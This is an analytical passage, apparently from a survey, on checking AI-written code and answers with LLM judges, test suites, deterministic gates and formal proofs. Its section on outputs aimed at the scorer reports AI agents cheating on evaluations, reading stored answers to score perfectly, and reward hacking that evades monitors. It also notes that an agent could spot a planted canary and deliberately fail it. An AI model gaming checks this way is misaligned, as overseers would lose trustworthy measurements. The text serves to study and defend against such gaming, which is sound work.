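Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. The basic correction is

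k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

so two such models that agreed on 91% of items would score (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by using the models' probabilities and by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models to exam-style questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since better models tend to resemble a good judge, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct and only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions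 (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models would have to be tested to see whether the trend has continued. If it has, a stronger judge could make many fewer errors than the one it replaces, but a larger share of those errors could fall on items the generator gets wrong.

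Panels of judges have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same sort would never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

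Kohli also reports how often unanimous verdicts were wrong, which the formula does not measure because it describes the precision of an average. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though not always in the same way. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Some of these errors may be defensible, because a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. That probably does not explain the whole result, since the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on a different task, which was to choose the better of two responses.

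Other panels have given similar figures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to validate labels for online shopping, 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt for a model already on the panel. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be worth paying for even if its votes overlap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed more with each other than with the labels on all seven sets of items graded on a scale. Either shared errors or noisy labels could produce that pattern.

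A buyer therefore cannot replace human labels with agreement between models. Nine model approvals of a program give much less assurance than nine independent reviews would, and the difference is greatest when the generator belongs to the same model family as the judges.

### What the judge never sees

Sometimes a judge cannot determine the right verdict because its input lacks the necessary information. Suppose a judge sees only the Lean file for `myMax`, in which both arguments are natural numbers. The choice of `Nat` is right if the Python function is only for non-negative integers, but wrong if the function must also handle negative numbers. The Lean file is the same in both cases, so the judge cannot tell them apart, however capable it is.

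In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran the same judges with and without the source material to measure how much such gaps lower accuracy. They tested the judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents and scored them by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

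| What the judge saw | Lowest of three judges | Highest of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.565 | 0.587 |
| The claim and its source | 0.775 | 0.795 |

The worst judge with the source document beat the best judge without it. The most expensive of the three judges cost 10 to 17 times as much to run as the cheapest, but using it did almost nothing to make up for a missing source document.

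A judge of this kind does more harm when a system acts on its complaints. Kumar and colleagues gave two small models instructions containing requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. A judge criticised the 1,080 responses, the models revised them, and the program counted how many requirements were met.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| No revision | 84% |
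| Judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| No criticism, only a request to revise | 87% |
| Judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| Exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

The judge that saw only the response led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. Over three rounds of revision on a subset of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 68.3%. Few teams would hide the whole task from a judge, but many keep some requirements in a system prompt that the judge does not receive. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the user's request without the detailed requirements, one round of revision still lowered the result by 8 points.

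Giving a judge more material does not always make it more accurate. For news summaries, showing the judge a human-written summary beside the article lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, apparently because it marked correct sentences wrong if the human summary left them out. A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer. A gold Lean file, like a human-written summary, is one of several acceptable answers, so a judge of formal statements might make the same mistake, though Kumar and colleagues did not test this.

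Their measurements are more convincing than the theory behind them. They wrote down 83 testable claims in advance, and of the 81 they tested, only 32 met their thresholds. The size of the harm also varied by task, and in arithmetic a bare request to revise did more damage than the uninformed judge did.

A badly worded question can keep a judge from using information it has. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether an explanation was correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely separated helpful explanations from unhelpful ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna ranked a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92%, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. Finding out which judge could answer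 this better question required an exact check of the outcome.

Testing the four CertJudge properties would not reveal that the judge lacks information unless an edit happened to depend on it. A tester can find missing information by listing everything the output must respect and checking which items reach the judge. A tester can also change the hidden material, such as the Python function's permitted inputs, and leave the output alone. A judge that never receives the material cannot change its score in response.

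### Outputs aimed at the scorer

A capable agent may also exploit the scoring process instead of doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, encountered this when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

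The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Excluding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. If a model honestly solves 5 of 20 tasks, honestly fails 5 and cheats on 10, for example, its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if it is excluded and 75% if it counts as success.

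Even the lowest figure could overstate the model's ability and understate how often it cheats, because any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as a success under every treatment. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate from one set-up may not carry over to another. METR relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

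Wahi describes a similar problem that a cleaner test environment solved. Agents with access to files found stored answers from earlier evaluations and scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. Without that access, they scored 68.1%. A defective case revealed the cheating, because no honest analysis could have passed it. Wahi's team now plants such a case, calls it a canary, and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. The canary can detect cheating by methods nobody has thought of, but an agent that recognised it could fail it on purpose.

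### Looking for failures before a generator does

Wahi tested whether better instructions would improve a judge of code quality by comparing its scores for 54 codebases with reference scores. The judge matched the reference exactly on 25 codebases with the original prompt, and on 23 to 25 across four rounds of revision. Making it write its reasons before its score raised the number to 28. Wahi concludes, as a design heuristic rather than a theorem, that structural constraints work better than advice. A gain of three codebases out of 54 is weak support even for a heuristic, and another model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores.

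A more direct approach is adaptive red-teaming, in which people or models search for wrong outputs that the judge accepts and use each result to choose the next attempt. Each one they find is a real failure of the judge, and the team can keep it as a test. To measure how readily agents exploit a flaw, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in text-based games so that a program can detect their use with certainty. However, agents may behave differently towards flaws that nobody planted.

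An unsuccessful search for exploits is weaker evidence than a successful one. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent failures put an upper limit of about 1% on that attacker's success rate, but the limit doesn't apply to other attackers. Training can also involve far more attempts than this. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024, so a judge could grade over a million outputs in one run. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes new gaming on an unmonitored dimension as the usual result of a repair. This happened to Liu and colleagues' safeguards.

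Fresh held-out tests address a different problem, the memorisation of test cases. A team sets some cases aside, optimises on the rest and checks whether the improvement carries over. On Wahi's largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, so the gain probably did not come only from memorising the training cases. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case changes the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

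New items do not help if the judge that scores them has the same weakness. For example, gpt-oss-120b also gave high scores to Liu and colleagues' models on held-out prompts, because the models' formula worked there too. To catch this, a team needs a new evaluator, preferably people or an exact check, as well as new items. The set of new items also becomes less useful as a test if a team uses it to choose among many prompts.

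### Gates that a judge cannot override

The remaining proposal limits the effect of the judge's mistakes by adding a deterministic gate, a program that applies a fixed rule, such as requiring code to compile and pass its tests. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that if an output must pass both the gate and the judge, the false-accept rate cannot exceed the gate's own, whatever the judge does. If passing either is enough, the judge can let through outputs that the gate rejects.

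Suppose the gate accepts 8% of wrong programs and the judge accepts 20%. The last column covers a generator that has learned to make the judge accept anything.

| Rule | False-accept rate if errors are independent | False-accept rate if the judge accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass both | 1.6% | 8% |
| Must pass either | 26.4% | 100% |

The guarantee comes with more false rejects. If the gate rejects 2% of correct programs and the judge rejects 10%, requiring programs to pass both rejects 11.8% of correct programs when the errors are independent. The 8% may also not hold against a generator that searches for the gate's errors. Stroebl and colleagues showed that repeated attempts can get an incorrect program past a test suite as well as a judge.

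Wahi builds a system on this principle. A proposed change to a prompt must pass mechanical checks, then a review by a language model, and the system keeps it only if the measured pass rate does not fall. The reviewer's approval cannot override a mechanical rejection. The design responds to a catalogue of failures that Wahi counts as eleven kinds, though it has twelve entries: four biases of judges, three faults in metrics or the code around them, two errors in reference labels and three forms of reward hacking.

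Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, the gates stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the mechanical checks and the reviewer, and only the re-run showed that they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This evidence is useful, but it comes from single runs on small suites, with models from one family and no public code.

Wahi acknowledges most of the system's gaps. Mechanical rules catch only what their writers anticipated. The catalogue lists three failures without a deterministic remedy, including judges that reject a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference. A more basic weakness is that language models also score some of the suites, so the pass rate can depend on a judge. The rise from 23.1% to 80.0% through favoured wording would have satisfied the rule that the pass rate must not fall.

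Deterministic code can also be wrong. In an early prototype of Wahi's, a change replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores, on average, than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection rule promoted the broken prompt. Only a human audit caught it, although Wahi includes the incident among the 13 that the gates stopped. A gate therefore needs its own tests, especially of what it does when an input is missing or malformed, where the safe default is to reject the change.

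For `myMax`, a gate could require that the Lean file compile and contain no `sorry`. Text written to persuade a judge would not get an unfinished proof past this gate. But the gate would accept the earlier file with swapped branches if its proofs were complete. Also requiring `myMax 7 3 = 7` would reject that file, though a different wrong function might still pass.

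## Checking AI-written code with tests and reviewers

Suppose a version of `my_max` works correctly except when its two arguments are equal, in which case it crashes. A tester who draws both arguments at random from the numbers 0 to 9,999 will pick an equal pair once in 10,000 draws on average. In general, if a program fails on a fraction ε of the inputs that a tester might draw, the chance that it survives k independent random tests is

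(1 − ε)ᵏ

For ε = 1 in 10,000 and k = 1,000, the faulty function would pass all 1,000 tests with probability (1 − ε)^k ≈ 0.905. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues use the same figures in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* to argue that benchmarks for AI-written code should require proofs as well as tests.

By the 3/n rule, it would take about 30,000 tests to bring the chance that the bug goes undetected below 5%. A computer can run that many tests of a small function in seconds, so the choice of inputs is often a bigger problem than the number of tests. Here, a single test with equal arguments finds the bug.

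For nearly a decade, the binary search in Java's standard library found the middle of a range by computing `(lo + hi) / 2`. The sum could exceed the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, but only in arrays with more than about a billion elements. No number of tests on smaller arrays would have exposed the bug.

The tester also has to know the right answer for each input. When nobody has written down the expected outputs, the tester can sometimes check a property instead. For `my_max`, the result should be at least as large as both arguments and equal to one of them, which a program can check for any random pair. Few programs have a property this short and complete.

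The stronger successors to HumanEval and SWE-bench indicate how much a test suite can miss. According to Amrollahi and colleagues, HumanEval+'s larger test suite failed about a third of the solutions that had passed HumanEval, and a later extension of SWE-bench's tests exposed 92 faulty patches. These added tests addressed false accepts, but two audits from 2026 found that false rejects are also common.

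### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench gives a model a problem report from an open-source Python project and the project's code, then runs tests that the model cannot see. The tests come from the developers' own fix and may depend on details of it that nobody could infer from the report. In 2024, software engineers reviewed a set of these problems to remove such cases, leaving the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

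OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flawed problems remained in the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

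In a problem from the pylint project, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions this name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error. In a problem from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the description mentions one fault in a function but the tests check for three, because the developers fixed all three together.

OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems. If the 362 problems that OpenAI didn't pick had no flaws, the rate for all 500 would be 16%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95 problems, and flawed tests could account for many of those failures.

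Tests that are too strict also favour models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one problem from the web framework Django, the tests relied on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which version of Django had introduced the parameter.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter selected 286 tasks for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. Neither review covered the other 445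 tasks, so the true number may be higher.

The flaw in some of these tasks is that an incomplete fix could pass, not that correct code is rejected. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests covered too little. The agents gave this label to only 4.1%.

The highest pass rate that OpenAI mentions is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The agents left 531 tasks without a confirmed flaw and the engineers left 482, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count and 105 by the engineers'. It may have passed them because the tests were lax, or by guessing unstated requirements or copying the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

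A team can measure its test suite's false-reject rate by collecting correct solutions that differ from the reference and counting how many fail. The solutions can come from several models, as long as people confirm they are correct. Reading a random sample of failed outputs takes less preparation and would quickly reveal a problem like the `get_annotation` import.

### Passing the tests without a proof

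Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often a model can prove that code which passes its tests is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote one program for each of 153 tasks from VeriBench and 189 from Verina, another benchmark for verified programming in Lean. The models received a formal specification but not the reference program. Each program then went through up to four steps:

1. Lean checked whether the program compiled, and the model could retry up to three times.
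2. Lean ran the task's tests.
3. If the program passed, the same model made up to 50 attempts to prove that it met the specification, with Lean's error messages as feedback.
4. If no proof succeeded, the model made up to 50 attempts to prove that some permitted input violated the specification.

This sorted the programs into five groups:

| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
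|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 32 | 45 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 61 | 8 | 52 |
| Passed, then proved correct | 29 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Passed, then proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, with neither proof | 113 (60%) | 59 (39%) | 101 (53%) | 43 (28%) |

The last group made up 28% to 60% of all outputs and 74% to 98% of the programs that passed their tests.

The experiment confirmed no false passes, so it measures a lack of evidence that programs are correct, not hidden bugs. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unresolved programs are probably correct, and every one they inspected was. They object that a user of such a program has only the tests to rely on.

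The size of the last group also depends on how well the models prove theorems. Each reply was limited to 4,096 tokens, which rules out long proofs, and a stronger prover would resolve more cases. Amrollahi and colleagues describe every VeriBench task as having a reference proof, but Miranda and colleagues reported that only about 57% of the theorems in an average gold file had a complete one. Unless the two studies used very different versions of the benchmark, the VeriBench results may also partly reflect specifications that nobody had yet proved.

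The search for wrong programs could also have been stronger. The model had to guess a failing input and then write a Lean proof about it. Where a computer can evaluate the specification, it would be easier to run the program on thousands of inputs and check each result. Without such a search, the zeros in the table are weak evidence that the tests missed no wrong programs.

To show that the approach extends beyond small exercises, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote Lean specifications for six bugs that developers had already fixed in projects from SWE-bench. One bug was in a SymPy function meant to generate the derangements of a list, the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The function compared each rearrangement with the sorted list instead of the original, so the bug did not affect lists that were already sorted. The faulty code had passed the project's tests, but the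 Lean specification distinguishes it from the fixed version.

The six Lean files are short, with a median of 28 lines. But they were written after the bugs were known, so it is unclear how often a specification written in advance would have covered the fault. The six cases are also the clearest of about twenty attempts. In the SymPy case, one extra test with the list [1, 0] would also have caught the bug.

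### Asking a judge for an input that breaks the code

A judge that calls a program wrong can support its verdict by giving an input on which the program fails. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model, to do this for competitive programming. ARBITER receives a problem statement and a candidate program, and can run code of its own. It returns a verdict and a diagnosis. If it rejects a program that compiles, it also returns a short script that generates a failing input.

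A separate system checks that the problem's rules permit that input, runs the candidate and a reference solution on it, and compares the results. ARBITER has no access to the reference solution or the official tests.

Deng and colleagues first tried rewarding the model only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could earn most of the reward by rejecting nearly everything. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

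In the final scheme, a correct rejection earns 0.05 points by itself. The model gets another 0.05 if its script runs, 0.10 if the input is legal, 0.75 if the input breaks the program, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. A correct acceptance earns the full 1.00 without further evidence, because no single input can show that a program is correct.

To test ARBITER, Deng and colleagues collected 900 programs, written by people and by five language models for 39 contest problems from 2026. A third of the programs were correct, so a judge that rejected every program would be right 66.7% of the time. Before training, the model was not much better than that, with an accuracy of 71.4%. Training raised its accuracy to 87.4%.

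Across this set and a second one containing only faulty programs, the model found a failing input for 62.7% of the wrong programs, up from 40.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75.7% without tools, so a team with access to a frontier model may not need a specially trained one.

ARBITER's rejections can be much more trustworthy than its acceptances. If the reference solution and the rule checker are sound, a rejection with a confirmed failing input is conclusive. Deng and colleagues describe two cases in which such an input broke a program that the official tests had accepted. An acceptance has no comparable support. For the 630 harder programs, the published precision and recall imply these errors:

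| Training | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty for false accepts | 46 of 420 (11%) | 49 of 210 (23%) |
| Extra penalty for false accepts | 31 of 420 (7%) | 78 of 210 (37%) |

The final version of ARBITER has no extra penalty. A team that mainly wants to avoid false accepts might prefer the version with the penalty, but neither comes close to the 1% bound discussed earlier.

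An input that makes a program fail can still come with a wrong explanation of the bug. Three competitive programmers examined 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses. Among programs that compiled, the accompanying input made the program fail for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. Developers can therefore trust a failing input more than the explanation that comes with it.

The verdicts also help choose among several attempts at a problem. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 66.2% of the problems in one coding benchmark when its attempts were chosen at random. Using ARBITER to choose among 64 attempts raised this to 82.6%, and a perfect choice would have reached 86.3%.

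Code written outside programming contests often has no reference solution to confirm a failure. A judge can still propose an input, but a person has to decide whether the input is permitted and what the right output would be. Making these decisions is usually far less work than reading the program. For example, if a function meant to return the larger of two numbers returns 3 for the inputs 3 and 7, a person can see the error without reading the code.

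### Recall depends on the number of false alarms

Many automated reviewers return written objections instead of failing inputs. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a language model read code written by another company's model and decide whether to block it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote solutions to short Python problems. Dong kept the solutions that passed a visible set of tests, then used a larger hidden set to identify 110 wrong ones and a sample of 150 correct ones.

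A reviewer's recall is the share of wrong programs it flags, or 1 minus its false-accept rate. Below, a program counts as flagged if any of the readings raised an objection of the required severity.

| Reviewer | What counts as a flag | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | Serious objections | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | Any objection | 34.5% | 19.3% |
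| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 readings | Serious objections | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8 readings | Any objection | 59.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 readings | Serious objections | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Three model families, 20 readings | Serious objections | 48.2% | 36.0% |

Judged by recall alone, Sonnet appears to miss almost everything under one counting rule and to catch more than any other reviewer in the table under the other, even though its comments are the same in both rows. Sonnet also ran with a setting that made its eight readings nearly identical, so repeating them added little, whereas Terra's recall rose from 10.7% with one reading to 30.0% with eight. Dong therefore treats the comparison as one between whole set-ups, not as a measure of each model's ability.

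About 10.8% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were wrong. Out of 1,000 passing solutions, Terra's eight readings would flag 32 of the 108 wrong ones and 143 of the 892 correct ones. Of the solutions without a flag, 9.2% would still be wrong, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a solution is correct. The flags are more useful for choosing which solutions people should read, because the 175 flagged solutions would include 32 wrong ones, compared with about 19 in a random selection of the same size.

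The reviewer's instructions also affected the results. When Dong added a sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests do not cover, the number of wrong programs it flagged rose from 10 to 25 out of 56, in a single reading. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose, by 12.5 percentage points, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

In another experiment, the reviewer read programs that each carried out one step of a scientific calculation. When the instructions presented the whole problem as the task, it flagged 87.7% of the wrong programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. After Dong rewrote the instructions around the single step, the figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. In some of its earlier objections, the reviewer had correctly pointed out that one step did not solve the whole problem.

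Some of the apparent misses may be due to the hidden tests. The first three model families Dong tried never flagged 57 of the 110 wrong programs. For 44 of these, two model raters agreed that the problem description did not specify the behaviour the hidden tests expected. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's audits, because no person rated the cases and Dong had not planned the analysis in advance.

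Apparent false alarms can also turn out to be correct. Dong built 74 reports of numerical results that were supposed to be free of errors, and the reviewer flagged 12. Eight of those flags identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. A team should therefore read the flags on supposedly correct code before counting them as false rejects.

### Weak reviewers of strong coding agents

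*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether smaller or older models can review a stronger agent's work. GPT-5.4 wrote patches for problems in ten Python projects, and 101 of its 154 submissions failed the official tests. In 76 of those failures, the agent had left out something the task required.

Omissions are hard to see in a patch, which shows only what changed. One patch for Django was supposed to reject every value except `True` and `False`, using the condition `not in (True, False)`. Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still got through. In a pilot set with nine omissions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model accepted all nine when it saw only the patch.

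Guo and colleagues then gave six reviewers an organised summary with the changed code, the requirements and a list of possible gaps that nobody had checked. In a separate condition, the reviewers also received the results of the official tests. These are the shares of patches that four of the reviewers rejected:

| Reviewer | Wrong patches, summary only | Correct patches, summary only | Wrong patches, with test results | Correct patches, with test results |
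|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

None of the models separated correct patches from wrong ones well when given only the summary. Llama rejected correct patches slightly more often than wrong ones, so it caught a high share of defects only because it rejected most patches.

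The near-perfect results in the last two columns are less impressive than they look, because the same official tests determined which patches counted as correct. A one-line program that copied the test result would score 100%. The experiment therefore measures whether a reviewer follows conclusive evidence, and Qwen 2.5 72B often did not. In further trials, small models sometimes cited a passing test and then reported it as failed. Guo and colleagues sensibly recommend applying a clear test result automatically, without asking a small model to interpret it.

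What Guo and colleagues call groundability is whether an independent check can settle the point in dispute. In practice, the official tests are not available, so they also built a system that creates its own checks:

1. It rejects submissions that change no code.
2. It rejects patches that introduce an error detectable without running the program.
3. A language model writes a test for the requested behaviour. The system keeps the test only if the original code fails it because that behaviour is missing, and then accepts or rejects the patch according to the result.
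4. Llama 3.1 8B reviews whatever remains, and may decline to decide.

On 121 new submissions, this system reached a decision on 89%. It rejected 76% of the wrong submissions but also 66% of the correct ones, and Llama caused 19 of these 21 false rejections. A third of the system's decisions were mistaken. Because 89 of the 121 submissions were wrong, rejecting all of them would have been mistaken only 26% of the time. Guo and colleagues describe their system as a stress test, not a reliable reviewer.

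The generated tests gave limited information. Patches that still failed their test were wrong 82% of the time, and patches that passed were correct 30% of the time. Both figures rest on at most 22 patches. About 30% of all submissions that changed any code were correct, so a pass barely changed the odds that a patch was correct. A larger sample might show that a pass is informative, although a single test can easily miss something the patch left out.

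### Checking one requirement at a time

Some requirements concern how an agent worked, such as whether it used the right tools, followed the project's rules or kept its hidden instructions confidential. Tests of the finished code cannot check these, so developers often list them in a rubric and have a judge assess the agent's work against it.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that measures how reliably LLM judges check outputs against rubrics. It contains 2,458 human-labelled items, 843 about coding agents and the rest about research reports. Each item pairs one requirement with one output. For coding, the output is a record of everything the agent did and averages 49,400 tokens.

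GPT-5.4 was the best judge on the coding items, with a balanced accuracy of 89.4%. Peng and colleagues also compared each human annotator's labels with the final ones, and the annotators averaged 90.5%, so the best judge was about as reliable as one trained person. Most judges were less accurate on coding items than on research reports, where the best score was 94.7%.

If a judge is right 90% of the time on each requirement and its errors are independent, it gets every item of a ten-item rubric right only 35% of the time. Real rubrics may also be harder to judge, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous or unverifiable requirements from theirs.

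The leading judges made different kinds of error. On coding items, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as mandatory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On average, the errors of these three models overlapped by 20.6%. If overlap is the number of shared errors divided by the number that either model made, independent judges with similar accuracy would overlap by only about 7%. The result would then be consistent with the panels in the previous section, whose members often made the same mistakes. A second model is therefore a useful check, but not a fully independent one.

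Peng and colleagues tried several ways of running the judges on a fifth of the benchmark. Checking four or five requirements in one call saves money, but it lowered every model's score on the coding items, often by ten points or more. Taking the majority of several votes by the same model helped, with most of the gain coming in the first three to five votes. Stricter instructions raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a team should repeat its measurements before using one judge's prompt with another judge.

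### Choosing a method for a piece of code

When a program has few possible inputs, a team can test all of them. A version of `my_max` for two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 inputs, and testing every one amounts to a proof if the expected results are right. When there are too many inputs to test them all, random testing works well if the tester can check a short property or compare the results with those of a slower, trusted program. Much of the effort should then go into unusual inputs, such as equal arguments, empty lists and the largest permitted values.

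Searching for counterexamples suits the same kind of code. It is especially useful when one agent wrote both the program and its tests, since both may reflect the same misunderstanding. The team should keep every failing input as a permanent test.

A short property rarely captures everything requested in a change to a large existing project. The project's own tests can show whether the change broke something that used to work. If a new test fails both before and after the change, the change deserves a closer look, although the test may be at fault. Passing tests give little assurance that nothing is missing, so someone should still compare an important change with the original request. A model reviewer can help decide which changes people read first, if the team has measured its false rejects as well as its recall. An automated judge can check requirements about the agent's conduct one at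 a time, while people label a sample of its verdicts.

Proofs are most worthwhile for code that has a short, stable specification and whose failures would be serious, such as a function that controls access to medical records. They are also a better safeguard when an agent can retry many times, because retrying doesn't make a false theorem provable. But the models in the five-way experiment proved at most 19% of their programs on either benchmark, so a team that insists on proofs will have to reject a lot of correct code or wait for better provers. The team can reduce this problem by requiring proofs only for the most critical part of the code. For the medical records, the agent might have to prove that the function never grants access to a user without permission, while ordinary tests cover the error messages.

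## Grading proofs written in ordinary mathematical language

A reviewer can't test a proof written in words and formulas by running it, as they could a program, so someone has to read it and decide whether each step follows from the ones before. Suppose a problem asks for every real number x with x² = 5x, and a solution starts by dividing both sides by x to get x = 5. The division is valid only when x ≠ 0, but the solution doesn't state this condition and misses the answer x = 0. Any later reasoning that relies on x = 5 being the only answer would also fail, even if its own steps were sound.

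A missing premise is hard to spot because it isn't on the page. Whether it matters also depends on the problem. A proof can divide by x without comment if the problem says that x is positive, but otherwise it may need to show that x isn't zero. Checking a sample of the steps helps little, because a random quarter of them will include a single bad step only a quarter of the time. A grader also can't require a proof to spell everything out, because mathematicians leave out whatever they expect their readers to fill in. A gap that loses a student marks may be acceptable in a paper for specialists.

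Comparing the final answer with a key avoids these difficulties, but a faulty argument can reach the right answer. For example, dividing x² = 5x by x wrongly discards the solution x = 0 but still gives the correct largest solution, 5. Many research problems also have no short answer to compare. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presents its attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

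### How often judges pass flawed proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with expert graders on 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems from ten fields, including analysis, number theory and graph theory. Five models tried to prove each result, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts with PhD-level training graded the proofs as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof passed if it got at least 0.9, which allows minor gaps in the explanation. Two experts graded each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements.

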